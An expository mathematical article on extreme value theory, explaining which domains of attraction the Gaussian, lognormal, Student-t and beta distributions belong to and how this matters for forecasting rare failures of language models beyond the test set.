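# Domains of attraction for Gaussian, lognormal, Student-t and beta-distributed scores

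## What is a domain of attraction, and why does it matter for counting rare failures?

Extreme value theory is the branch of probability that studies the largest or smallest of many random quantities, such as the highest flood in a century or the biggest insurance claim in a year. Its central result concerns the maximum of many independent draws from one distribution, shifted and rescaled to suit the number of draws. If the distribution of this rescaled maximum converges as the number of draws grows, the limit must be a Gumbel, a Fréchet or a reversed Weibull law. The domain of attraction of a law is the set of distributions whose rescaled maxima converge to it. Smith and Weissman, in *Extreme Values*, credit Fisher and Tippett with identifying the three laws and Gnedenko with the first rigorous proof that there are no others.

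People who test AI systems have adopted the theory because their samples are too small to measure rare failures directly. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a test set for a language model typically holds hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure too rare to appear in the test can therefore happen daily once the model is deployed.

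### Counting failures beyond the test data

Each query gets a risk score that measures how close the system came to failing on it, with higher scores being worse. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the number of tokens in the response, because runaway responses waste computing power. A query counts as a failure if its score is above a fixed threshold u. The survival function S(x) = 1 − F(x) is the probability that a random query scores above x, where F is the cumulative distribution function of the score. On average, n random queries produce n·S(u) failures.

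*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives a numerical example. A chat model almost always refuses a certain harmful request, but about one prompt in a hundred million will probably get it to comply, so S(u) is 10^(−8). A test of a million prompts will contain 0.01 such prompts on average, so it will almost certainly find none. A deployment of ten billion prompts will contain about a hundred.

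The hard part is estimating S(u). Every test score lies below u, so the fraction of test queries scoring above u is zero. But a million-prompt test would most likely give zero whether S(u) were 10^(−7), which would mean a thousand failures in deployment, or 10^(−12), which would mean probably none. More testing helps only up to a point. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) study events with probabilities between 10^(−5) and 10^(−9) and consider plain sampling infeasible there. Where there are no data, any statistical guarantee needs an added assumption, as Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) stress in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*. Assuming that the score distribution belongs to a domain of attraction is a fairly mild assumption of this kind, because it restricts only how S(x) decreases at the top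 of the score range.

The upper endpoint is the lowest value that the score cannot exceed. It is at most 1 for a score that is a probability, and infinite for many other scores. If u lies at or above the upper endpoint, no deployment of any size produces a failure. The one-in-n level Q(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, so S(Q(n)) = 1/n. A deployment of n queries therefore has on average one score above Q(n).

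### The largest of n scores

Write M_n for the highest of n scores. It stays at or below u only if every single score does, so for independent scores

P(M_n ≤ u) = F(u)^n = (1 − S(u))^n ≈ exp(−n·S(u)) when S(u) is small.

The maximum score therefore exceeds the threshold u exactly when there is at least one failure, and the chance of this is about 1 − exp(−n·S(u)), where n·S(u) is the expected number of failures. The chance and the expected count are close only when the expected count is well below one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a million queries a day, each with a 10^(−6) probability of a harmful output. The expected count is one a day. A footnote in the paper also puts the chance of at least one harmful output at approximately 1, but it is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%.

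The simplest distribution to work through is the exponential, with S(x) = e^(−x) for x ≥ 0. Setting e^(−x) equal to 1/n gives Q(n) = log n (all logarithms here are natural). Subtract that from the maximum:

P(M_n − log n ≤ x) = (1 − e^(−(x + log n)))^n = (1 − e^(−x)/n)^n.

Since (1 − c/n)^n tends to e^(−c) for any fixed c, the right-hand side tends to exp(−e^(−x)), which is the Gumbel law. It converges quickly. At x = 0, the exact value is 0.349 for ten scores and 0.3677 for a thousand, and the limit is 0.3679.

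So as n grows, the distribution of the maximum of n exponential scores soon stops changing shape and only shifts upward, in step with log n. Going from a million test queries to ten billion in deployment raises the one-in-n level from 13.8 to 23.0. A tester who knew the scores were exponential could calculate this without seeing any score near 23.

### The three laws

The general theorem has the same form. Suppose that there are constants a_n > 0 and b_n for which the distribution of (M_n − b_n)/a_n converges to a limit that is not concentrated on a single point. Then, up to a shift and a change of scale, the limit is

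exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)), wherever 1 + ξx > 0,

for some number ξ, the shape parameter. At ξ = 0 the formula stands for its limiting value, exp(−e^(−x)). de Haan (1976), in *Sample Extremes*, offers a proof short enough for an elementary course. A lemma that he takes from Khinchine rules out a distribution's having two essentially different limits, so no distribution belongs to two domains.

A distribution is in the Gumbel domain if ξ is zero, the Fréchet domain if ξ is positive, and the reversed Weibull domain if ξ is negative. The calculation for the exponential works almost unchanged for a Pareto distribution, which has a power of x as its survival function and is a simple member of the Fréchet domain, and for the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, which is a simple member of the reversed Weibull domain.

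| Parent distribution | S(x) | Q(n) | Rescaled maximum | Its limiting law | ξ | Effect on Q(n) of ten times the queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | e^(−x), x ≥ 0 | log n | M_n − log n | exp(−e^(−x)) | 0 | rises by 2.3 |
| Pareto | 1/x, x ≥ 1 | n | M_n / n | exp(−1/x), x > 0 | 1 | becomes ten times as high |
| Uniform | 1 − x, 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 1 − 1/n | n(M_n − 1) | exp(x), x < 0 | −1 | gap below 1 shrinks to a tenth |

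The last column shows why the domain of attraction matters in practice. As queries accumulate, the largest Pareto score soon passes any threshold. The largest exponential score also eventually passes any threshold, but it grows by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in queries. The uniform score never exceeds 1.

The upper endpoint is infinite whenever ξ is positive, finite whenever ξ is negative, and can be either when ξ = 0. De Haan's example of a finite endpoint with ξ = 0 is S(x) = e^(1/x) for negative x, which ends at zero but belongs to the Gumbel domain, so a ceiling on a score does not determine its domain. Some distributions belong to no domain of attraction. De Haan shows this for the geometric distribution, which takes only whole-number values, and Smith and Weissman show it for the extremely heavy tail S(x) = 1/log x. A distribution's domain, if it has one, depends on how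 S behaves near the upper endpoint.

The same ξ describes how far scores exceed a high threshold t. The fraction of queries scoring above t that also score above t + y is close to (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ) for some scale σ. If t lies inside the test data, a tester can measure S(t) directly and fit σ and ξ to the scores above t. Multiplying S(t) by the fitted fraction at y = u − t, and then by n, gives an estimate of n·S(u) even though no test score came near u. An error in ξ directly affects this estimate.

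### Two distributions with Weibull's name

The ordinary Weibull distribution does not belong to the "Weibull domain". Reliability engineers use it for lifetimes; its survival function is exp(−x^k) for x ≥ 0, with k > 0, and it has no upper limit. For k = 1 it is simply the exponential. For any other k, take an exponential score and raise it to the power 1/k: the result has exactly this distribution. The largest of n such scores is then the largest of n exponential scores raised to the power 1/k. For large n the largest exponential score is log n plus an amount G that follows the Gumbel law, and

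(log n + G)^(1/k) ≈ (log n)^(1/k) + (G/k)·(log n)^(1/k − 1).

The right-hand side is G rescaled and shifted, so the limit is Gumbel (ξ = 0) for every k.

The confusing name comes from the theory of minima. The smallest of many lifetimes cannot fall below zero, and after rescaling it typically follows an ordinary Weibull law. The smallest of a set of numbers is minus the largest of their negatives, so results about minima become results about maxima when the sign is changed. This turns the floor into a ceiling and the Weibull law into its reflection, which is why careful writers call it "reversed", though many omit the word. Fitting an ordinary Weibull distribution to risk scores therefore assumes that they have no ceiling, whereas placing them in "the Weibull domain" assumes that they have one. Schwarzer and Niekum also use the "Weibull position", i/(M + 1), to estimate the survival function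 at the i-th highest of M test scores. This estimate works for any continuous distribution and implies nothing about the domain.

### Logits, probabilities and classifier scores

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, the network computes a raw number, called a logit, for every candidate. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives the candidates' probabilities. With only two candidates, the first logit minus the second equals log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the first candidate's probability. This difference is also called a logit. Logits can serve directly as risk scores. Parulekar and Liu count an event whenever a chosen target token has the largest logit, which is equivalent to scoring each query by the target's logit minus the highest rival logit and using a threshold of u = 0.

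A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular output, and it cannot exceed zero. For a string of tokens, it is the sum of each token's log-probability given the tokens before it.

The elicitation probability, a term from Jones and colleagues, is the probability p that one sampled answer to a query shows a given type of behaviour. Models usually choose their tokens at random according to the computed probabilities, so a query that the model nearly always refuses may still occasionally get a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues convert p into an elicitation score, ψ = −log(−log p), which has no upper or lower limit.

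A classifier score is a second model's rating of an answer. Angell and colleagues use a judge that returns 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they treat an answer as harmful if it scores 0.75 or above.

Suppose that someone samples 10,000 answers to one query and that this judge rates 100 of them at 0.75 or higher. Those ratings belong to the individual answers. The query has an estimated elicitation probability of 100/10,000 = 0.01. The logarithm of that is −4.605, the logit is log(0.01/0.99) = −4.595, and ψ is −log(4.605) = −1.527. Other probabilities convert in the same way:

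| Elicitation probability p | log p | Logit | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −9.210 | −9.210 | −2.220 |
| 0.01 | −4.605 | −4.595 | −1.527 |
| 0.5 | −0.693 | 0 | 0.367 |
| 0.99 | −0.010 | 4.595 | 4.600 |

Every column ranks the queries in the same order, so n·S(u) is the same on every scale as long as we convert the threshold too. But the spacing between scores differs. From p = 0.5 to p = 0.99, the log-probability rises by less than 0.7, while the logit rises by 4.6. Changing the scale can therefore change the shape of the tail, and possibly the domain of attraction.

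A threshold on the elicitation probability picks out queries that often produce the behaviour, but it misses harmful answers that arise by chance from very many safe-looking queries. If a million queries a day each have a 10^(−6) chance of producing a harmful answer, we expect one harmful answer a day, even though no query comes near any sensible threshold.

### Two assumptions

All of this assumes that the scores are independent and that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum make both assumptions when they set up the forecasting problem.

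The expected count n·S(u) still holds when the scores are not independent, because expectations add regardless, but the law of the maximum may not hold. For example, failures might average one a day but arrive in batches of a hundred because users copy a working prompt from each other. The chance of any failure on a given day is then about 1%, instead of the 63% it would be if failures were independent.

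If evaluation and deployment queries follow different distributions, even the expected count is wrong, because S(u) depends on the query distribution. Eshra and colleagues treat the probability of a severe response as a property of both the model and the prompt distribution, and they present their figures as reference measures rather than estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Jones and colleagues assume the distributions are equal and leave shifts to later work, though they acknowledge that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model and users may find new uses for it.

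A test may be unrepresentative even if its prompts come from the same distribution as those in deployment. If the dangerous prompts in Schwarzer and Niekum's example are a separate kind, a million test prompts will probably include none, and a ξ fitted to the test scores will describe only the other kinds. Schwarzer and Niekum also tested a forecast that assumed a Gumbel tail on real user prompts marked as toxic, and it was too low for all eleven models.

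## How can one tell which domain a distribution belongs to?

The exponential, Pareto and uniform distributions are simple enough that we can find the limit of the rescaled maximum directly. For most distributions it is easier to check how S(x) behaves near the upper endpoint. Some tests use only S, while others also need a density but are usually easier to apply.

### Regular and slow variation

A positive function U varies regularly at infinity, with exponent ρ, if for every x > 0

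U(tx)/U(t) → x^ρ as t → ∞.

For U(t) = t^ρ the two sides are equal at every t. Other regularly varying functions behave like a power only far out. If ρ = 0, the ratio tends to 1 and the function varies slowly. The logarithm is the standard example, because

log(tx)/log t = 1 + (log x)/(log t) → 1.

The function log t varies slowly, since doubling t raises it by 5% when t is a million and by 2.5% when t is a trillion. Any function that tends to a positive limit, such as the arctangent, also varies slowly. Multiplying a power of t by a slowly varying function gives a regularly varying function with the same exponent, so t^ρ·log t has exponent ρ.

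*On Regular Variation and Its Application* (de Haan, 1970) gives three examples that fail the test. For U(t) = e^(−t) and x > 1, the ratio U(tx)/U(t) is e^(−t(x − 1)), which tends to zero, so e^(−t) falls faster than any power. For U(t) = 2 + sin t, the ratio keeps oscillating. Less obviously, a function can fail even if it stays close to a power of t. An example is t rounded down to the nearest power of e, which is always within a factor e of t. When t doubles, this function sometimes stays the same and sometimes grows by a factor e, so the ratio has no limit.

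The definition could require only that the ratio have some positive limit h(x), without specifying that h is a power. Multiplying t by xy is the same as multiplying it by x and then by y, so h(xy) = h(x)·h(y), and the only measurable functions that satisfy this equation are powers.

### Gnedenko's conditions for the Fréchet and reversed Weibull domains

In 1943 Gnedenko gave necessary and sufficient conditions for all three domains. A distribution belongs to the Fréchet domain exactly when S varies regularly with a negative exponent −α, and then ξ = 1/α. To see why regular variation is sufficient, divide the maximum by the one-in-n level Q(n). The expected number of scores above x·Q(n) is

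n·S(x·Q(n)) = [n·S(Q(n))] · [S(x·Q(n))/S(Q(n))].

The first bracket equals 1 by the definition of Q(n). The second tends to x^(−α) because Q(n) grows without limit. Since P(M_n ≤ u) ≈ exp(−n·S(u)), the distribution of M_n/Q(n) tends to exp(−x^(−α)), which is the Fréchet law. The converse is harder to prove, and de Haan added a lemma to repair an apparent error in Gnedenko's proof.

A distribution belongs to the reversed Weibull domain exactly when its upper endpoint, ω, is finite and S behaves like a power of the distance to ω:

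S(ω − hx)/S(ω − h) → x^α as h → 0.

Here ξ = −1/α. For S(x) = (1 − x)² between 0 and 1, the distance to the endpoint is h = 1 − x and S = h², so α = 2 and ξ = −1/2. The condition here is the Fréchet condition applied to 1/(ω − X), which goes to infinity as X approaches ω, instead of to the score X.

The earlier example S(x) = e^(1/x) has a finite endpoint but fails this condition. At a distance h below the endpoint, S is e^(−1/h). Halving h multiplies S by e^(−1/h), which tends to zero as h does. If S behaved like a power of h, this factor would tend to a positive constant.

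### The Gumbel domain

Gnedenko's condition for the Gumbel domain is that some positive function g exists for which

S(t + x·g(t))/S(t) → e^(−x) for every real x, as t → ω.

In other words, the excess of a score over a high threshold t, measured in units of g(t), is approximately exponential. The condition doesn't specify g, so if the limit fails for one g, another might still work. According to de Haan, Gnedenko himself considered the condition neither final as theory nor very satisfactory in practice. Oliveira (2017), in *Attraction Structure and Speed of Convergence*, still describes the Gumbel case as the one that is not easy to work out.

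De Haan removed the guesswork. He proved that if any g works, then the mean excess works:

m(t) = (∫ from t to ω of S(s) ds)/S(t).

This is the average amount by which scores above t exceed t. We can now settle membership by checking one limit, with m in place of g. For the exponential distribution m(t) = 1, and S(t + x)/S(t) equals e^(−x) exactly. If the score has a suitably smooth density f, the reciprocal hazard r(t) = S(t)/f(t) can replace m(t), and de Haan's form becomes

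S(t + x·r(t))/S(t) → e^(−x).

Computing r requires no integration. Von Mises's condition, described below, makes precise how smooth f has to be.

De Haan also found an equivalent condition that uses only the first two moments of the excess. In the Gumbel domain, the mean squared excess over t, divided by twice the square of the mean excess, tends to 1, which is its value when the excess is exponential. Liao and Peng (2016), in *De-Haan Type Conditions for Max Domains of Attraction*, restate the criterion for all three domains. For ξ below 1/2, their limits combine to give a limiting ratio of (1 − ξ)/(1 − 2ξ). For a uniform score on [0, 1], the excess over t is uniform between 0 and h = 1 − t. Its mean is h/2 and its mean square is h²/3, so the ratio is 2/3, which matches the formula at ξ = −1. When the tail is so heavy that the mean squared excess is infinite, the criterion needs an extra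 power of x as a weight.

Oliveira gives a condition on quantiles that also covers all three domains. One consequence concerns successive tenfold increases in the number of queries:

(Q(100n) − Q(10n))/(Q(10n) − Q(n)) → 10^ξ.

When n is large, each tenfold increase in n raises the one-in-n level by about 10^ξ times as much as the previous one did. In the exponential, Pareto and uniform examples, this holds exactly for every n. The full condition requires the corresponding limit for every pair of factors, not only 10 and 100.

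### Von Mises's conditions on the density

Von Mises published simpler conditions in 1936. They require a density, and they are sufficient but not necessary for membership in a domain. The right-hand column lists them as they appear in *Von Mises Conditions Revisited* (Falk and Marohn, 1993).

| Domain | Upper endpoint ω | Necessary and sufficient condition on S | Sufficient condition on the density f |
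|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet, ξ = 1/α | infinite | S(tx)/S(t) → x^(−α) | x·f(x)/S(x) → α |
| Reversed Weibull, ξ = −1/α | finite | S(ω − hx)/S(ω − h) → x^α | (ω − x)·f(x)/S(x) → α |
| Gumbel, ξ = 0 | finite or infinite | S(t + x·m(t))/S(t) → e^(−x) | m(x)·f(x)/S(x) → 1 |

All three density conditions concern the hazard f/S, or equivalently its reciprocal r. In the Fréchet case r(x) grows in proportion to x, with slope ξ. In the reversed Weibull case r(x) shrinks in proportion to the distance from the endpoint, again with slope ξ. This suggests a single condition,

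r′(x) → ξ as x → ω,

which Smith and Weissman use for all three domains. It is slightly more demanding than the conditions in the table, because r itself must have a derivative, but it does not require us to guess the domain first.

The proof starts from the fact that −log S has derivative f/S = 1/r. Integrating from t to t + x·r(t) gives

S(t + x·r(t))/S(t) = exp(−∫ from t to t + x·r(t) of du/r(u)).

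Now measure the distance above t in units of r(t), by writing u = t + s·r(t). The integral becomes

∫ from 0 to x of r(t)/r(t + s·r(t)) ds.

If r′ is close to ξ near the endpoint, r is nearly a straight line there. Moving up by s·r(t) changes r by about ξ·s·r(t), so r(t + s·r(t)) ≈ (1 + ξs)·r(t). The integrand is then about 1/(1 + ξs), and the integral is about log(1 + ξx)/ξ. Hence

S(t + x·r(t))/S(t) → (1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ),

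with e^(−x) as the limit when ξ = 0. Finally, set t = Q(n), so that S(t) = 1/n. The expected number of scores above Q(n) + x·r(Q(n)) tends to (1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ), and the distribution of the rescaled maximum tends to exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)). So Q(n) is a suitable shift for the maximum and r(Q(n)) a suitable scale.

Smith and Weissman make the approximation exact by showing that, for each t and x, the ratio equals (1 + r′(y)·x)^(−1/r′(y)) for some y between t and t + x·r(t). The distribution of excesses over a threshold therefore depends on the shape r′ near that threshold, whatever the limit of r′.

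| S(x) | r(x) | r′(x) | Limit ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−x) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/x | x | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − x, for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 1 − x | −1 | −1 |
| exp(−x^k) | x^(1 − k)/k | ((1 − k)/k)·x^(−k) | 0 |
| e^(1/x), for x < 0 | x² | 2x | 0 |
| 1/(x log x), for large x | x·log x/(1 + log x) | 1 − log x/(1 + log x)² | 1 |

In the first three rows, r′ is constant, so the local shape equals ξ everywhere. In the other rows, the local shape only approaches ξ, sometimes slowly. For example, for the ordinary Weibull distribution with k = 1/2, r′ equals 1/log n at the one-in-n level, which is 0.072 at one in a million and 0.043 at one in ten billion.

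### A distribution that only Gnedenko's condition can place

A small ripple in the tail can break von Mises's conditions without changing the domain. Take

S(x) = (π/x)·(1 + (sin x)/(2x)) for x ≥ π.

The ripple shrinks as x grows, and x·S(x) tends to π. So S varies regularly with exponent −1, and Gnedenko's condition puts the distribution in the Fréchet domain with ξ = 1. Its density is

f(x) = (π/x²)·(1 − (cos x)/2 + (sin x)/x),

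which is positive throughout. But x·f(x)/S(x) behaves like 1 − (cos x)/2 for large x. It swings between about 1/2 and 3/2 forever, so von Mises's Fréchet condition fails. The single condition fails even more badly, because the swings in r′(x) grow in proportion to x. Differentiation has magnified a ripple that hardly affects S.

Such examples need a density that keeps rising and falling. De Haan proved that if the density never increases near the endpoint, the conditions in the right-hand column of the first table are necessary as well as sufficient. For r′ → 0 to be necessary in the Gumbel case, his theorem also requires the density to flatten out steadily as it falls.

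Falk and Marohn cite Sweeting's result that von Mises's conditions hold exactly when the density of the rescaled maximum converges to the density of the limiting law, uniformly on bounded intervals. Belonging to a domain requires only that the probabilities converge. The expected number of failures, n·S(u), depends only on S, so a distribution like the rippled one causes no problem for a forecast.

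Von Mises's condition comes close to describing every member of the Gumbel domain. Balkema and de Haan (1971) proved in *On R. von Mises' condition for the domain of attraction of exp(-e^-x)* that S belongs to this domain exactly when S(x)/S*(x) → 1 for some survival function S* that satisfies the condition r′ → 0. Every member's survival function is therefore a smooth one multiplied by a factor that tends to 1.

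### Tail equivalence and mixtures

Two distributions are tail equivalent if they have the same upper endpoint and the ratio of their survival functions tends to a positive, finite constant c at that endpoint. If one of them belongs to a domain of attraction, the other belongs to the same domain. With the same shift and scale for both, the expected number of scores above the rescaled level is (1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ) for one distribution and c·(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ) for the other. A further shift and change of scale removes the factor c without changing ξ.

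A distribution can stay in the Gumbel domain under larger changes to its tail. De Haan showed that if a distribution with an infinite endpoint is in this domain, so is any distribution whose tail differs from its tail by a regularly varying factor. A tail that behaves like x³·e^(−x) is therefore in the same domain as e^(−x). In the Fréchet domain, the same factor would change ξ. For example, multiplying x^(−4) by x³ raises ξ from 1/4 to 1.

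Tail equivalence gives a simple rule for mixtures. Suppose that a fraction p of queries has survival function H(x) and the rest have L(x), so that

S(x) = (1 − p)·L(x) + p·H(x).

If L(x)/H(x) tends to zero at the upper endpoint of H, then S(x)/H(x) tends to p. The mixture is therefore tail equivalent to H, its heaviest component, and belongs to H's domain no matter how small p is. A component with a higher endpoint always has a heavier tail than one with a lower endpoint, and between two power tails, the one with the smaller α is heavier.

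Suppose one query in a million has a Pareto score with H(x) = 1/x and all the others have exponential scores with L(x) = e^(−x). The mixture is in the Fréchet domain with ξ = 1. Yet the Pareto component contributes less to S(x) than the exponential one for every x between 1 and about 16.6, and only about one query in eight million scores above 16.6. A test of a million queries contains one Pareto query on average, and half of all Pareto scores are below 2, so the test scores will usually look exponential. If the failure threshold is 30 and the system receives ten billion queries in deployment, the exponential component contributes about 0.001 expected failures and the Pareto component contributes 333.

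The same difficulty arises if Schwarzer and Niekum's rare dangerous prompts are a separate kind of prompt. Even knowing the domain of attraction of the whole mixture would not be enough to forecast the expected count, which also depends on p.

The rule covers a fixed, finite number of components. With infinitely many, the mixture can leave the domain to which every component belongs. Let each query have an exponential score with its own rate λ, and let λ vary across queries with density e^(−λ). Then

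S(x) = ∫ from 0 to ∞ of e^(−λx)·e^(−λ) dλ = 1/(1 + x).

Every component is in the Gumbel domain, but the mixture is in the Fréchet domain with ξ = 1. No component has the heaviest tail, because for any rate λ some queries have a smaller rate.

### Distributions with no domain

A distribution whose survival function varies slowly has too heavy a tail for any domain. For S(x) = 1/log x, defined for x ≥ e, the one-in-n level is e^n, and

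P(M_n ≤ x·e^n) = (1 − 1/(n + log x))^n → e^(−1) for every x > 0.

For large n, the maximum has about a 37% chance of being negligible compared with Q(n) and a 63% chance of being enormously larger. No other shift and scale gives a proper limit. The reciprocal hazard is r(x) = x·log x, and its derivative, 1 + log x, grows without bound. Taking the logarithm of the score makes a proper limit possible, since log X has the Pareto survival function 1/y.

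Oscillations that never die away can also prevent convergence. Smith and Weissman give the example S(x) = (1 + δ·sin(log x))/x for large x, where δ is small but not zero. Multiplying x by a constant shifts the phase of the sine, so S(tx)/S(t) keeps oscillating as t grows. They also report Resnick's result that if we draw one score from this distribution and another from its counterpart with −δ, the distribution of the larger one does belong to a domain. The oscillations in the two tails cancel, leaving a survival function close to 2/x.

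For S(x) = exp(−x − sin x), with x ≥ 0, de Haan's version of the Gumbel condition makes the failure easy to prove. The endpoint is infinite, which excludes the reversed Weibull domain, and S falls faster than any power, which excludes the Fréchet domain. The mean excess m(t) repeats itself every 2π, because the sine does. At t = 2π, 4π, 6π and so on, it therefore has the same value, which we can call c, and

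S(t + cx)/S(t) = exp(−cx − sin(cx)).

The right-hand side is the same at each of these points and is not e^(−x), so the distribution is not in the Gumbel domain either. This matters little in practice because S(x) is always within a factor of e of e^(−x), so a forecast based on the exponential distribution would be wrong by a factor of at most 2.7.

Distributions of whole-number scores can fail to belong to any domain of attraction because their survival functions have jumps. The three limiting laws are continuous, so a distribution belongs to a domain only if, among scores of at least k, the fraction equal to k tends to zero as k approaches the upper endpoint. In the geometric distribution with P(X ≥ k) = 2^(−k), that fraction is always one half. In a Poisson distribution it tends to 1, because each value becomes ever less likely relative to the one before it. The maximum of a million Poisson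 scores with mean 1 has an 89% probability of being 8 or 9, and no rescaling can turn so few values into a smooth curve.

A score that takes only whole-number values can still belong to a domain. Rounding a Pareto score with S(x) = 1/x down to a whole number gives P(X ≥ k) = 1/k. The fraction of scores at or above k that equal k is then 1/(k + 1), which tends to zero, so the rounded score stays in the Fréchet domain. Rounding an exponential score down to a whole number gives a geometric distribution, which belongs to no domain. If the rounding is fine, losing the domain has little practical effect. For example, rounding an exponential score down to two decimal places changes n·S(u) by about 1% at most.

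Finally, a distribution belongs to no domain of attraction if its top value ω has positive probability p. The maximum of n scores equals ω with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which tends to 1. For p = 0.001 and 10,000 scores, this probability is 99.995%. The expected number of scores above a threshold is at least np if the threshold is below ω, and zero otherwise. Since np grows without limit, no choice of shift and scale can make this expected number converge to a finite positive value, as all three laws require. Judge scores on a coarse grid therefore belong to no domain if the judge sometimes awards the top score.

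## Which domains do the Gaussian, lognormal, Student-t and beta distributions belong to?

The Gaussian and the lognormal belong to the Gumbel domain. The Student-t with ν degrees of freedom belongs to the Fréchet domain with ξ = 1/ν, and the beta distribution with parameters a and b belongs to the reversed Weibull domain with ξ = −1/b. Each assignment follows from a short calculation with the reciprocal hazard r(x) = S(x)/f(x), because the derivative r′ tends to ξ. The same calculation gives the shift and scale of the maximum, and the distance between r′ and its limit at the score levels that tests and deployments reach. That distance is surprisingly large for the Gaussian and the lognormal.

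Shifting a score or multiplying it by a positive constant does not change r′ at the one-in-n level, so it is enough to consider the standard version of each distribution.

### The Gaussian

The standard Gaussian density is φ(x) = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π), and its derivative is −x·φ(x). Differentiating r = S/φ therefore gives

r′(x) = x·r(x) − 1.

The survival function has no closed form, but integration by parts gives

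S(x) = φ(x)/x − ∫ from x to ∞ of φ(t)/t² dt.

The integral is positive, so r(x) is below 1/x. It is also less than S(x)/x², since 1/t² is largest at t = x, and rearranging gives r(x) > x/(x² + 1). A slightly sharper upper bound, (x² + 2)/(x³ + 3x), appears in *On the norming constants for normal maxima* by Gasull, Jolis and Utzet (2013). Putting the lower bound and this sharper upper bound into the formula for r′ gives

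−1/(x² + 1) < r′(x) < −1/(x² + 3) for every x > 0.

Both sides tend to zero, so ξ = 0. But r′ is negative at every positive x, so a Gaussian tail always slightly resembles the tail of a score that is bounded above.

The Gaussian's reciprocal hazard, r = S/f, shrinks to zero, so its hazard f/S grows without limit. It therefore fails a stricter version of von Mises's Gumbel condition, discussed by Falk and Marohn, that requires the hazard to approach a positive constant. Membership of the Gumbel domain requires only that the slope of r tend to zero, while r itself may tend to zero, approach a constant or, as with the lognormal, grow without limit.

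### Shift and scale for the largest Gaussian score

Write z_n for the one-in-n level of the standard Gaussian. The general theory allows z_n as the shift and r(z_n), or its approximation 1/z_n, as the scale:

P(M_n ≤ z_n + x/z_n) → exp(−e^(−x)).

For a formula in n, replace S(x) by φ(x)/x and set it equal to 1/n. Taking logarithms,

z²/2 + log z + (1/2)·log(2π) = log n.

The first term on the left dominates, so z_n is roughly √(2 log n). Using this rough value inside the small term log z gives z_n² ≈ 2 log n − log(4π log n), and expanding the square root gives the usual closed form:

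z_n ≈ √(2 log n) − log(4π log n)/(2√(2 log n)).

At one in a million, this approximation gives 4.766, and the true value is 4.753. Gasull and colleagues prove that z_n² always lies between 2 log n − log(4π log n) and 2 log n.

√(2 log n) alone is not accurate enough to replace z_n in the limit theorem, even though the ratio of the two tends to 1. The error must become negligible compared with the scale 1/z_n, but divided by that scale it grows like (1/2)·log(4π log n). For a billion scores, √(2 log n) is 6.44 and z_n is 6.00. Only about one Gaussian score in 16 billion exceeds 6.44, so using it as the one-in-a-billion level would overstate the frequency by a factor of about 16.

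Gasull and colleagues also propose a better closed form. With L = log(n²/(2π)), it is

z_n ≈ √(L − log L + (log(2 log n + 1/2) − 2)/L),

which at one in a million agrees with the true value to within 0.0001.

Better constants have limited benefit because the distribution of the Gaussian maximum approaches the Gumbel law very slowly. Hall proved in 1979 that the largest difference between the two distribution functions is of order 1/log n, and that no choice of shift and scale improves on that order. Gasull and colleagues lowered his bound from 3/log n to 1/log n, for n of at least 5, by using the exact z_n with the scale z_n/(1 + z_n²). They computed the actual difference numerically as about 0.015 for a thousand scores and 0.005 for ten billion.

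Convergence is even slower when the shift is the simpler closed form and the scale is 1/√(2 log n). Lei, Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes*, show that the largest difference then behaves like (log log n)²/(16e·log n). The extra factor (log log n)² comes entirely from this choice of shift and scale.

### The lognormal

A lognormal score is X = e^(σZ), where Z is a standard Gaussian and σ > 0. Unlike the standard deviation of a Gaussian, σ is not a mere change of scale, because it raises e^Z to a power. (Adding a constant to the exponent would only multiply X.)

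X exceeds x when Z exceeds z = (log x)/σ, so the survival function of X at x is the Gaussian one at z. The density is φ(z)/(σx). Writing r_G for the Gaussian's reciprocal hazard,

r(x) = σx·r_G(z) ≈ σ²x/log x.

By the product and chain rules,

r′(x) = σ·r_G(z) + r_G′(z).

Both terms tend to zero as x grows, so ξ = 0 and the lognormal is in the Gumbel domain, like the Gaussian. However, the positive term shrinks like σ/z, which is slower than the negative term's 1/z².

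The lognormal tail falls faster than any power law but slower than any exponential. The logarithm of S(x) is roughly −(log x)²/(2σ²), compared with −α·log x for a power law x^(−α) and −λx for an exponential, and (log x)² grows faster than log x but slower than x. When σ = 1, one score in a thousand exceeds 22, and 7.7% of those exceed 44. One in a million exceeds 116, and 2.6% of those exceed twice that. One in a billion exceeds 403, and 1.1% of those exceed twice that. With a power-law tail, this percentage would approach a positive constant.

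Moments separate the two domains in the same way. De Haan notes that a score in the Fréchet domain has an infinite p-th moment (counting only its positive values) for every p above α = 1/ξ, while a score in the Gumbel domain with no upper endpoint has finite moments of every order. The p-th moment of the lognormal is e^(p²σ²/2), which is finite for every p, so the lognormal is not in the Fréchet domain. But the average of e^(λX) is infinite for every λ > 0, so S cannot fall as fast as any exponential.

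The shift and scale follow from the Gaussian's, because the largest lognormal score is e^(σM_n), with M_n now the largest of n standard Gaussians. For large n, M_n is close to z_n + G/z_n, where G follows the Gumbel law. So

e^(σM_n) ≈ e^(σz_n)·e^(σG/z_n) ≈ e^(σz_n)·(1 + σG/z_n).

The last step is valid because σ/z_n tends to zero. The shift is therefore e^(σz_n) and the scale is σ·e^(σz_n)/z_n, as Smith and Weissman also find. For σ = 1 and a million scores, the shift is 116 and the scale is about 24.

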